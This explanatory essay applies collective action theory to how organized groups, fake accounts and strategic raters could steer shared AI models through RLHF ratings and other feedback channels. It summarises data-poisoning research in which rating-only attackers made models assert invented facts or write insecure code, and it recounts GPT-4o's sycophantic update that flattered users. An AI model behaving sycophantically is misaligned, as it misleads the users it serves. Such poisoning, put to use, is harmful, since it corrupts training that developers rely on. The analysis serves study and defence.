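# Collective action and organized minorities in shaping shared AI

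## Shared AI, its input channels and the case for worrying about coalitions

Shared AI is a model or assistant whose default behavior is the same for a very large number of users. Examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The developer sets the defaults, but people outside the company have some influence on them through rating buttons, surveys, advice to the company and public complaints. Developers use some of this feedback when they train the next version. An input channel is any route by which outsiders affect a model's behavior.

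A change in the defaults reaches every user at once, so some people have good reason to want one. A manufacturer would gain if the assistant favored its products, and a political movement would gain if the assistant adopted its vocabulary. One user among millions has almost no effect on the model, but an organized minority, or coalition, could manipulate it. A coalition is a small share of the affected people who coordinate what they send. This idea comes from collective action theory, the study of when people with a common interest act on it together. How well it fits shared AI depends on how ratings change the model's behavior.

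### How feedback becomes behavior

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it on sample answers they consider good. Most feedback enters after that, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices to predict how well people would like any given answer. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model stands in for the raters, their choices also shape replies to questions that no rater saw.

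The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, present in this form:

$$\Pr(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) \approx \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two answers, and r is the score. The probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

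The formula does not record who made a choice. When raters disagree, the fit blends their preferences, and An and Du cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that this blending amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. Raters who understand the rule can therefore have a reason to misstate their preferences, just as voters can. The comparison with elections is limited because voters choose among fixed candidates, while an assistant can produce endlessly many answers and keeps changing as ratings come in.

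Some developers also train models on the reactions users leave through buttons in their products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions on its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They then added its score to the existing scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, giving the new score a light weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%. The assistant's tone also became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

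The 0.1% figure matters for manipulation because a coalition in an open channel has to outweigh only the people who rate, and they may be a tiny fraction of the model's users. Han and colleagues also left adversarial reactions in the training data, because filtering had helped little, and relied on the safety score to offset them.

Developers decide how much a feedback button affects a model, and they have changed their minds about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company began withdrawing the update four days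 after the rollout started. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, judges models of user signals unsuitable for direct optimization, partly because people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The system's developers used these models' scores only to help rank candidate answers.

### Open, sampled and invited channels

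A rating button is an open channel because anyone can use it and participants select themselves. The French government's public arena, documented in *compar:IA* (2026), is also an open channel. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the platform collects the votes as French-language preference data. An organizer with a mailing list could quickly send people there to vote.

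In a sampled channel, the developer picks the participants, usually at random or by quota. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, a behavior specification (a developer's published document on how its model should act). Participants agreed with a ranking derived from the Spec about 80% of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and after internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. A coalition cannot send its members into a panel like this. If they make up 1% of the pool and the draw is random, they can expect about ten of the 1,000 seats.

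Invited channels are for named people or organizations. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these dialogues might inform Claude's constitution, its specification of how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that document is part of training and directly shapes what Claude does. Because so few people take part in these dialogues, a single remark can have a lot of influence. After one session on the role of mentors in moral development, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Versions with the tool built into Claude's decision loop misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though the company has not yet separated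 the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing.

Public pressure on the developer can also bypass these arrangements. Users complained loudly about the flattering GPT-4o, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The complaints were probably one cause among several, since OpenAI was also watching internal signals that weekend. Criticism can also influence the written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public critiques, feedback forms and efforts to gather democratic input among the sources of past changes. Any employee may propose an edit, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The document is still changing, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, reorganized it around five values.

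The other way for outsiders to influence a model is to publish text where the model will learn from it in training or retrieve it while answering. They can do this without an account with the developer or an invitation.

| Route | Who may take part | What it costs | Who decides what becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel | Anyone | Seconds per rating | The developer, by weighting ratings in training |
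| Sampled channel | People the developer picks | Time, and only after selection | The developer's staff, in internal review |
| Invited channel | Named people and organizations | Meetings, plus the standing to get an invitation | The developer, usually case by case |
| Public pressure | Anyone who can attract attention | Anything from a post to a lawsuit | The developer, or a court |
| Published text | Anyone who can publish where models read | Writing and placing the text | Mostly data filters and search systems |

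### Organized, strategic and fake input

Suppose an association of beekeepers thinks a popular assistant is too relaxed about pesticides. If it asks 2,000 members to rate the assistant's answers on the subject, and each member rates them as he or she sees them, that is honest reporting by an organized group. If it tells members to mark down every answer that mentions a benefit of pesticides, including answers they think accurate, that is strategic misreporting, which means stating preferences one does not hold in order to move the result toward those one does. If the association instead has one employee run 2,000 accounts, the participants are fake. All three might look like the same burst of ratings in the developer's logs.

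Voting theory distinguishes the first two cases. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, use the standard definition, under which a voter manipulates by casting a vote that does not reflect his or her true preferences and getting a better outcome as a result. Beekeepers who rate sincerely are not manipulating, however well organized they are. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to RLHF. In their model, each rater has a true reward function, and a strategic rater answers as if it were a different one. A training method is strategyproof if honest answers always serve a rater at least as well as any others. They distinguish this from adversarial corruption, in which an attacker tampers with some fraction of the data, because a strategic rater is pursuing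 his or her own preferences about how the model behaves.

Fake accounts violate a different norm, that each person counts once. The employee with 2,000 accounts may sincerely hold the opinion they all express. On most views, then, misreporting and using fake accounts count as manipulation, but honest mobilization does not.

Honest mobilization can still mislead a developer. If 5,000 other people have rated answers about pesticides, ratings from 2,000 sincere beekeepers will shift the average considerably, and a developer who takes that average as the opinion of all users will be wrong. Pluralists, who regard competition among organized groups as a legitimate way to make collective decisions, would reply that the beekeepers did what interested citizens ought to do.

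### The argument and what would refute it

The case for worrying about coalitions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No individual's input noticeably changes a shared model.
2. The coordinated input of a group can change it, even when the group is a small share of participants.
3. Small groups whose members each have much at stake form coalitions more readily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.
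4. Organized coalitions are therefore the main source of manipulation of shared AI.

Premise 1 fails if one ordinary user can change the model for everybody, and there is evidence that this can happen. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies. Hundreds of these interactions in the training data could make small open models assert invented facts or write insecure code, with little effect on their general ability. In the main experiments, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were hostile, a far higher share than one person could reach among millions of ratings. But other researchers have found that the absolute number of bad examples matters more than their share, and if that holds here, a large pool of ratings offers less protection. At the least, premise 1 needs rewording. One rating may be negligible, but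 hundreds from one person on a narrow subject may not be, unless the channel limits how much each person can send.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a similar result. Under one existing method of combining raters' preferences, a single strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that rater, cares about. This is a worst case in a simplified model, so it shows that such situations exist but not how often they arise. Premise 1 was already implausible for invited channels.

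The clearest support for premise 2 comes from elections. Earlier theorems showed that, among n voters, a coalition much smaller than √n is almost always powerless, while one much larger than √n can almost always elect whomever it likes. Mossel and colleagues build on these theorems, showing that the change between the two is gradual. Consistent with this, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that a coalition of about √n voters could get a randomly chosen candidate elected roughly half the time. In an electorate of a million, √n is a thousand voters, or 0.1%.

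A small bloc can decide an evenly balanced question because independent votes on it nearly cancel. If a million people choose between two answers at random, the totals will typically differ by around a thousand, so a bloc of several thousand will usually decide the result. If opinion leans 51 to 49, the gap is 20,000 and a bloc of a thousand won't change the result. The theorems assume independent votes and a real chance for every candidate, so they are most informative about questions on which the crowd has no firm view. They also describe elections, and a reward model is not an election. Premise 2 would be in doubt if coordinated groups of realistic size failed to influence models in training experiments, or if developers routinely filtered them out.

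Premise 3, that small groups with concentrated stakes act more readily than large, loosely connected crowds, comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Evidence that such crowds act just as readily now that acting can mean tapping a screen would count against it.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises were true, because "main" compares coalitions with other sources of manipulation. One person with thousands of fake accounts has the influence of a coalition without having to organize one, so if fake accounts are cheap, Olson's theory does little to predict who the manipulators will be. Coalitions may also find that honest mobilization works well enough, in which case they would influence the AI without manipulating it. A record of actual attempts, showing who made them and which ones worked, would settle the matter. The GPT-4o update is a documented case of user feedback helping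 to change a shared model for the worse, and OpenAI's account of it mentions no coalition, only many users giving a thumbs-up to answers they liked.

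## Why small groups organize and large groups often do not

A large group can agree unanimously on what it wants and how to get it and still do nothing, because each member would rather the others contributed. Olson (1965) made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action*, at a time when many economists, political scientists and sociologists assumed that people who share an interest will act on it together. Most of these scholars also assumed that individuals pursue their own interests, and Olson argued that the two assumptions contradict each other.

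A public good for a group benefits every member, whether or not they helped to produce it. A tariff, for example, protects manufacturers who didn't pay for the lobbying as well as those who did. In Olson's account, any common goal becomes a public good for the group once somebody achieves it, so every organization that serves a common interest has to deal with free riders, who enjoy the good and leave others to provide it.

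Olson compared the problem of organizing a large group to a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would gain from a higher price, but a firm that limited its output alone would lose sales and barely move the price. Each firm therefore keeps expanding its output, which drives the price down. Similarly, a firm that pays dues to the industry's lobby gives up money and barely changes what the lobby can achieve. Olson also pointed out that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can draw on.

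### When one member will pay for everyone

Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F_i the fraction of that value that goes to member i, and C the cost of obtaining the good. Member i gains by paying the entire bill if

$$F_i V > C$$

In a group of ten equals, no member will buy the good alone unless its total value to the group is more than ten times its cost, and in a group of a million, that multiple rises to a million.

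Olson called a group privileged if at least one member passes this test. Such a group will probably get the good, though he acknowledged that the members might all wait for a while, each wrongly expecting another to provide it.

In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the shared good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. If one stops contributing, the burden on the others grows and they may stop too. Each member knows this and may keep contributing to prevent it, so the group may or may not get the good.

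A latent group is so large that no member's contribution noticeably affects the others. Because nobody reacts when a member contributes nothing, nobody has a reason to contribute. Such a group acts only if someone supplies selective incentives, which reward only the members who contribute or penalize only those who do not. Compulsory union dues are an example.

Olson argued that fear of starting a general collapse would not make members of a large group pay, because the loss of one dues payer adds nothing noticeable to anyone else's burden and so wouldn't drive the others away. He was equally doubtful about a pledge drive in which the project goes ahead only if nearly everyone signs. Signing brings a member nothing unless that one signature decides whether the project goes ahead, and if every signature is needed, each member can hold out for a bribe.

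### Ten firms and 100 million users

Suppose a change to an assistant's defaults, such as recommending certain brands, is worth $1 million to each of ten firms but costs each of 100 million users 20 cents in slightly worse purchases. A campaign for or against the change costs $50,000 and succeeds if nobody campaigns on the other side.

| | Firms | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 100 million |
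| Stake per member (F_i × V) | $1 million | $0.20 |
| Total stake (V) | $10 million | $20 million |
| Stake per member compared with the $50,000 cost | 20 times the cost | 1/250,000 of the cost |

Any one of the firms would pay for the whole campaign, because it would still come out $950,000 ahead. A user who paid for the opposing campaign would spend $50,000 to save 20 cents, though each user would owe only a twentieth of a cent if they all split the cost equally. The firms are a privileged group and the users a latent one, so the change goes through even though the users lose twice what the firms gain.

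The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had noticed the same pattern in tariffs. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, quote his example of a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, who will work much harder for it than the thousand will against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup much smaller than the whole may gain by supplying the good for everybody. Here 250,000 users, a quarter of one percent, would break even by paying 20 cents each, and a million users paying 5 cents each would come out 15 cents ahead. But any one of that million would do better still by keeping the 5 cents, so the subgroup has its own free-rider problem.

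The firms also have a free-rider problem over how much to spend. Suppose another $100,000 would raise the campaign's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The increase is worth $500,000 to the ten firms together but only $50,000 to each, so no firm pays for it. Olson expected this kind of shortfall in almost every voluntary group, because members stop paying when their own share of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost.

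If the stakes are unequal, with $5.5 million for one firm and $500,000 for each of the other nine, the extra campaigning is worth $275,000 to the large firm and $25,000 to each of the others. The large firm pays the entire extra cost and gets 55% of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and suggested that it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the burden in alliances such as NATO. An unequal group can also act where an equal group of the same size would not.

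### Whether size itself is the obstacle

Olson concluded more generally that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a small subset of members becomes less likely to gain enough to justify providing the benefit on its own, and organizing everyone becomes harder. His evidence included a study of subgroups in a large bank, where those that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is fairly weak support because a bank can choose the size of its subgroups, and their members do not have to find one another.

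The general conclusion fails when the good does not shrink as more people share it. Doubling the membership then halves F_i but doubles V, so F_i × V stays the same and the condition for acting alone is no harder to meet. The 100 million users fail that condition because 20 cents is less than $50,000, and ten users with the same stake would fail it too. Olson conceded something like this in a footnote. If one member of a small group would gladly pay for a cheap good, and millions of people join at no extra cost, that member still has reason to pay. He considered the case trivial in practice, and added that the amount supplied would be a tiny fraction of what the enlarged group ought to have.

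Olson distinguished exclusive goods, which members divide, from inclusive goods, which they share. A cartel's higher price is an exclusive good because buyers will take only so much at that price, so one firm's extra sales come out of another's. A law that a lobby wins is usually an inclusive good because new beneficiaries take nothing from the old ones. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that this difference reverses one of Olson's results. As a group grows, it supplies less of an exclusive good in total, but more of an inclusive one.

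Olson's analysis left out income effects, which amounts to assuming that members cut their contributions by a full unit for every unit that others provide. But people who receive part of a good free are better off, and they normally use some of that gain to have more of the good, so they cut back by less than a full unit.

Suppose each member of a group would volunteer ten hours a month if no one else did, but works half an hour less for every hour that others put in. One person then supplies 10 hours a month, two supply 13.3, ten supply 18.2 and a hundred supply 19.8. Each of the hundred works only about 12 minutes, but together they do almost twice as much as one person would alone. Olson was still right that large groups fall further short of what would be best for them, since far more than twice the work would be worthwhile when a hundred people benefit.

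For users, an AI default is an inclusive good, because one person's use of a better assistant does not make it worse for anyone else. But Chamberlin's result hardly applies to the users in the example. His analysis leaves out fixed costs, and the $50,000 campaign is entirely a fixed cost, so a few thousand dollars in small donations would buy nothing. His analysis fits a rating button better, because each rating adds a little to the total.

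The firms may be in a different position, because if the assistant steers a fixed amount of business toward the brands it favors, an eleventh brand takes sales from the first ten. *Type of Goods and Collective Action* explains that Olson expected groups seeking exclusive goods to try to stay small and to insist that every member take part, because a single holdout can capture the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The firms would therefore be selective about allies, while the users could accept anyone.

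### Why a larger group may need fewer contributors

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, traced the dispute to the cost of the good. They agreed with Olson about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people sharing them. Their example is a university department whose computer terminals must be open to all members. Half the members want to work at any one time, so a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. Everyone shares each terminal equally, so a member who buys one for $500 gets a tenth of its use in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. A self-interested member would therefore buy one only if full use of it were worth more than $5,000 to them in the small department, or $50,000 in the large one.

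Few of the goods that political groups seek are like this. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Economists call this property jointness of supply, and when it is complete, the number of other beneficiaries has no bearing on whether a given person should pay. A larger group then has an advantage, because it is more likely to include someone who cares enough and can afford it. If the chance that a randomly chosen member would pay the whole cost is p, the chance that a group of n members includes at least one such person is

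$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% for a group of 10, a little over 60% for a group of 100, and nearly 100% for a group of 1,000.

The paradox in the title of Oliver and Marwell's paper concerns goods that several people must pay for together. They imagined computer users chipping in for a $125 software package. If everyone will give exactly $5, it takes 25 people, however many users there are. If the average is still $5 but a few people will give much more, the critical mass (the smallest number of contributors who can cover the cost) falls as the group grows. With a moderately skewed spread of contributions, it was 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. Larger groups contain more of the rare big givers, so fewer people can cover the cost, and those few are easier to organize.

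An AI default comes close to complete jointness, because getting a developer to reverse a bad one costs roughly the same whether the assistant has a million users or 100 million. This theoretical correction to Olson therefore fits AI defaults best, and it changes the lesson of the example. No user in the example resists because each loses the same 20 cents, but real users' losses vary far more. Suppose one user in ten million loses more than $50,000, perhaps a small manufacturer whose products the assistant has stopped recommending. An assistant with a million users has about a 10% chance of having at least one such user, while one with 100 million would have ten on average.

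Those ten still have to learn what is happening, and if none of them will pay alone, they have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell regarded this as the real obstacle to collective action. Very wealthy people tend to know other very wealthy people, and the residents a planned expressway would hurt most live near each other, in its path. Users of an AI assistant mostly work alone and can't see who else received the same answer, though some belong to trade associations, unions or patient groups that could connect them.

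Oliver and Marwell also cited field research. One study of American race riots in the 1960s found that the size of a city's Black population predicted disorder and that nothing else seemed to matter. Another found that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. These findings contradict the idea that large groups stay passive, but they are weak evidence of how willing the average member was to act. A demonstration needs a minimum number of people, and a large university can reach that number even if only a small proportion of its students would ever join.

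### When both sides campaign

Neither Chamberlin nor Oliver and Marwell put an opponent into the problem. Esteban and Ray did, in a model in which each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort that all groups spend. Each member weighs the cost of his or her own effort against a better chance at the prize. For a member of group i, which has N_i members, the prize is worth

$$w_i = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\frac{M}{N_i}$$

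P is the part that every member enjoys in full, M is the part that the members divide equally, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the public part.

Whether size helps depends on two quantities. One is θ, the share of a member's prize that is public, or λP divided by w_i. The other is α, the elasticity of marginal cost: the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort increases by 1%. The larger of two groups wins at least as often as the smaller if

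$$\theta \ge 1-\alpha$$

where θ is the figure for the smaller group and α takes its lowest value over all levels of effort.

If the cost of effort rises with its 1.5th power, α is 0.5, and the condition holds when at least half of each member's prize is public. If cost rises faster than the square of effort, α is above 1, and larger groups win more often even when the prize is entirely divisible. Many people each doing a little can then produce more total effort than a few people working hard, because the few soon reach a point where doing more is very difficult.

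Each extra hour of campaigning in a week tends to be harder to spare than the last. The same may not be true of each extra dollar, at least for those who can borrow freely. Esteban and Ray therefore expect groups that campaign with money to be narrow and groups that campaign with time to be broad.

An AI default is entirely public for the users, so θ is 1 and the condition holds. That does not make them the favorites, however, because the theorem compares groups that differ only in size, and in the example one firm has five million times as much at stake as one user. Putting the example's numbers into the model, with the cost of effort proportional to its (1+α)th power, gives the users' odds against the firms:

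$$\frac{p_{\text{users}}}{p_{\text{firms}}}=\left[\frac{0.20}{1{,}000{,}000}\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10}\right)^{\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}$$

The users win about once in five million contests when α is 0, less than 1% of the time when it is 0.5, 59% when it is 1, and more than 99% when it is 2. Their larger total loss can outweigh the firms' concentration if heavy effort is burdensome enough.

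The users' success in the last two cases depends on almost all of them contributing a tiny amount, and the model assumes that the first bit of effort is no burden. In practice, a user has to notice the default, understand what it does and find a way to object. At $12 an hour, 20 cents pays for one minute of a user's time. The model therefore overstates the users' chances of success unless taking part requires almost no effort.

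### Group size in the laboratory

Field studies rarely separate the effect of group size from the effects of members' wealth, stakes and connections, so economists have tried to isolate it in experiments. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100.

Participants received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token they kept earned them one cent, while each token they put into a group account earned every member, including the giver, a smaller amount. In most of the experiments this amount was 0.30 or 0.75 cents, a marginal return of 0.30 or 0.75 per person. At 0.30, giving up a token costs the giver 0.7 cents, while the group receives 1.2 cents in total if it has four members and 30 cents if it has a hundred. A participant therefore earns the most by giving nothing,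 whatever the others do.

Paying so many people in cash would have been expensive, so most participants were economics students who played for extra course credit. Their rounds were several days apart, and a student who missed one counted as giving nothing.

At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. In the last round, more than a third of the participants in the hundred-person groups gave nothing, while 15% to 20% gave everything. Three sessions with 40 people playing for cash produced more giving than the sessions for credit, so the students' generosity was not simply a result of the low stakes of a grade bonus.

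These results refute the idea that group size alone causes free riding, but they are consistent with much of Olson's argument. Isaac and colleagues kept each person's return constant as the group grew, whereas Olson had expected it to shrink. Keeping it constant also made cooperation more valuable in large groups. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation earns each person 10 cents more per round than universal free riding in a group of four, and $14.50 more in a group of a hundred. In an earlier paper, *Group size effects in public goods provision* (1988), Isaac and Walker let the return fall as groups grew from 4 to 10, and the larger groups did worse.

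In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) studied groups closer to Olson's latent group. Groups of up to 100 people, in which one contribution made almost no difference to anybody, provided the public good much as small groups did. In a related study, described in a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, the team linked four German laboratories to run groups of 60 and 100 with returns of only 0.02 and 0.04. The return strongly affected giving, but group size had almost no effect.

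This is good evidence that people contribute more than pure self-interest would lead them to, but applying it to the 100 million users is a long extrapolation. A user who paid for the $50,000 campaign would get 20 cents back, a return of 0.000004, which is 5,000 times lower than the lowest of those laboratory returns. Participants in an experiment also know that the public good exists and that they have to decide whether to contribute, while most users of an assistant may never hear that a default has changed.

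### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for groups that had solved such problems outside the laboratory. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines communities that manage a shared resource themselves, such as Swiss villages with common pastures and farmers who share irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. She concentrated on groups of 50 to 15,000 people, so a group did not have to be tiny to govern itself.

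The long-lasting communities tended to have clear rules about who belonged, a say for members in changing the rules, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offenses. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the common pasture as it could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the limit kept half of the fines. Because monitoring benefits the whole village, people are tempted to free ride by leaving it to others, and the fines gave the official a private reason to monitor.

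The communities Ostrom studied show that people can create selective incentives without a state or an employer to impose them. These communities also had advantages that the users of an assistant lack. A herder depends on the pasture for a living, can see whose cows are on it and will deal with the same neighbors for decades. The closest equivalents among AI users are probably professions and trades whose work depends on an assistant and whose members already have an association.

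### Stakes, connections and premise 3

Premise 3 in the argument about coalitions, that small groups with concentrated stakes organize more readily, combines a claim about stakes with a claim about size. The claim about stakes follows from Olson's condition, and the experiments support it, since people gave more when their own return was higher. The claim about size, however, fails for goods that cost the same however many people share them, and an AI default is such a good. Size matters less than how unequally the stakes are spread within a group and whether the people with the largest stakes can find each other.

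Large size can be an advantage once a group has organized. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) applies Olson's ideas to the AI industry's influence on government, and lists the number of votes a group can deliver as one source of its power, along with the location of those votes, money and public sympathy. An AI developer, though not elected, also has reason to listen to someone who can speak for many of its customers.

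The firms in the example should therefore expect some opposition, mostly from the few users who lose far more than 20 cents, such as a manufacturer that the assistant no longer recommends or a trade association acting for several such manufacturers. These opponents may well ask for something different from what other users would want. The manufacturer would be satisfied if the assistant recommended its products too, but that would not help people who are paying a little more for slightly worse purchases.

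## Whether near-zero participation costs end the free-rider problem

Olson's argument starts from a cost that each person would rather leave to others, such as union dues or the $50,000 campaign in the example of the ten firms and the 100 million users. Rating an assistant's answer takes only a few seconds, so a user gains little by leaving it to others. If that ends the free-rider problem, premise 3 is much weaker, because the users could act on their 20-cent losses about as readily as the firms act on their million-dollar gains.

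### The case that free riding fades

Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin argued in 2003 that Olson had built his theory before cheap mass communication existed, and that the new technology invalidated his claim about the advantage of small groups. Bimber, Flanagin and Stohl went further in *Reconceptualizing Collective Action in the Contemporary Media Environment* (2005), describing collective action as people carrying private interests across a boundary into public view. When crossing is difficult, people decide whether it is worth it, the decision Olson analyzed. They do it with little calculation, and sometimes without meaning to, when crossing is easy. Free riding can take more effort than contributing if the software by default publishes what people do.

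In one example, an IBM employee sent the chief executive an angry e-mail about pensions. Colleagues forwarded it, strangers started discussion groups, and by September 1999 the employees had a union affiliate that nobody had planned at the start. Also in 1999, the US Libertarian Party started a chain e-mail against a proposed banking regulation. The party had only 40,000 members, but regulators received about a quarter of a million messages, with almost no coverage in the traditional press. People passed the appeal to their own friends, which they might not have done if the party had asked for their address books.

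W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg gave the idea its best-known name, connective action, in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), whose title plays on Olson's. People share their own version of a cause through their own networks, as Occupy supporters did with personal stories under the slogan "We are the 99 percent." They enjoy expressing themselves this way, so nobody has to supply a selective incentive, and much of the coordination that organizations used to provide happens through social media.

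The complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o fit this description fairly well, since users could entertain their followers with the silliest things it had told them. Ratings fit it badly because only the developer sees a thumbs-down, so the person who gives one gets no audience and no reply.

### What ten seconds is worth

Political scientists have a standard way to describe the choice, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook introduced in 1968 to explain why people vote. A person takes part if

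$$pB + D > c$$

Here p is the effect of one contribution on the chance of getting the result, B is what the result is worth to the contributor, D is the satisfaction of taking part, and c is the cost.

Suppose a rating takes ten seconds, which is worth about 5 cents to someone who values an hour at $18. If the chance that the rating changes the outcome (p) is one in a million and the user's benefit from that change (B) is $100, the expected benefit (pB) is a hundredth of a cent. The 5-cent cost is 500 times that. Redesigning the button so that a rating took two seconds would reduce the ratio to 100, and the user would still not press it without D, the value they get from participating itself.

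If one rating has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, a rating that costs 5 cents is worth making for its expected benefit alone to anyone with more than $50,000 at stake. A firm with $1 million at stake expects to gain $1 from each rating, 20 times the cost, and would keep rating for as long as it was allowed to. For a user who stands to lose 20 cents, the cost is 250,000 times the expected benefit. Low costs therefore also help people with large stakes, who have reason to take part even if they do not enjoy it.

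With a million raters whose opinions nobody can predict, one in a million is a reasonable guess for p, the chance that a single rating decides the outcome. If the developer follows the majority and opinion is known to be evenly split, p is higher, at roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of raters. With a million raters, that is one in 2,500, so a rating is worth 4 cents to a user with a $100 stake in the outcome, which nearly covers the cost of rating. With only 10,000 raters, p is one in 250 and a rating is worth 40 cents, which exceeds the cost even for someone who takes no pleasure in rating. Users therefore have more reason to rate when fewer others do. But they would have to know that opinion was closely split and that few others were rating, and an assistant's interface doesn't show them either of these things.

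For most people, then, D determines whether they participate. It only has to exceed 5 cents, and irritation, gratitude, loyalty to a cause, or habit could supply that much. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large Chinese assistant, reports that users press the dislike button without deliberating, as an immediate reaction to an unsatisfactory answer. This supports Bimber and colleagues' view that people cross a low boundary without calculating. It also means that the impulse comes from the answer on the screen. A default that quietly steers people toward slightly worse purchases may never irritate anyone, so it would draw few spontaneous thumbs-down even if it cost users $20 million in total.

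### The costs that stay

The ten seconds cover only pressing the button. A user who wants to change a default has to notice it first. Ten minutes spent comparing an assistant's recommendations with independent reviews costs $3 at the same hourly rate, 60 times as much as the rating.

The user also has to know which rating helps. A thumbs-down on an answer that recommends a certain brand might train the reward model to penalize the brand, all recommendations, or long answers. The last is plausible because Hong and colleagues found that wordiness was the most common fault in the poorly received answers they collected.

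Finally, users have to agree on a target. If a thousand people who dislike commercial bias each mark down a different kind of answer, their ratings may not noticeably affect any one kind.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving useful feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They also draw on research in organizational psychology, according to which people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the thought, time and social awkwardness involved. In a second study, 20 people used both ChatGPT and an interface with aids aimed at those barriers, and the aids led them to give more and better feedback. Design therefore accounts for part of the burden of giving feedback, but both studies concerned people working on their own tasks, who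 had a private reason to make the effort.

An organization can do most of this work once on behalf of everyone. If working out what to rate takes $3 worth of time, 5,000 unconnected users would spend $15,000 worth of time doing it separately, while an association could assign it to one person and send the others a message. Bimber and colleagues argue that every collective action still requires a way to find, reach and coordinate interested people, and that the new technology only removes the need for a formal organization to do it. In the banking case, a political party chose the target and wrote the first message.

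### How often users give ratings

Measured participation is very low. In a random sample of 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. In the same sessions, users repeated their request 10,337 times and rephrased it 4,773 times, so dissatisfaction was common but users rarely reported it with the dislike button. Hong and colleagues explain that pressing the button contributes almost nothing to the user's task and brings little immediate benefit, which is close to what Olson would have said.

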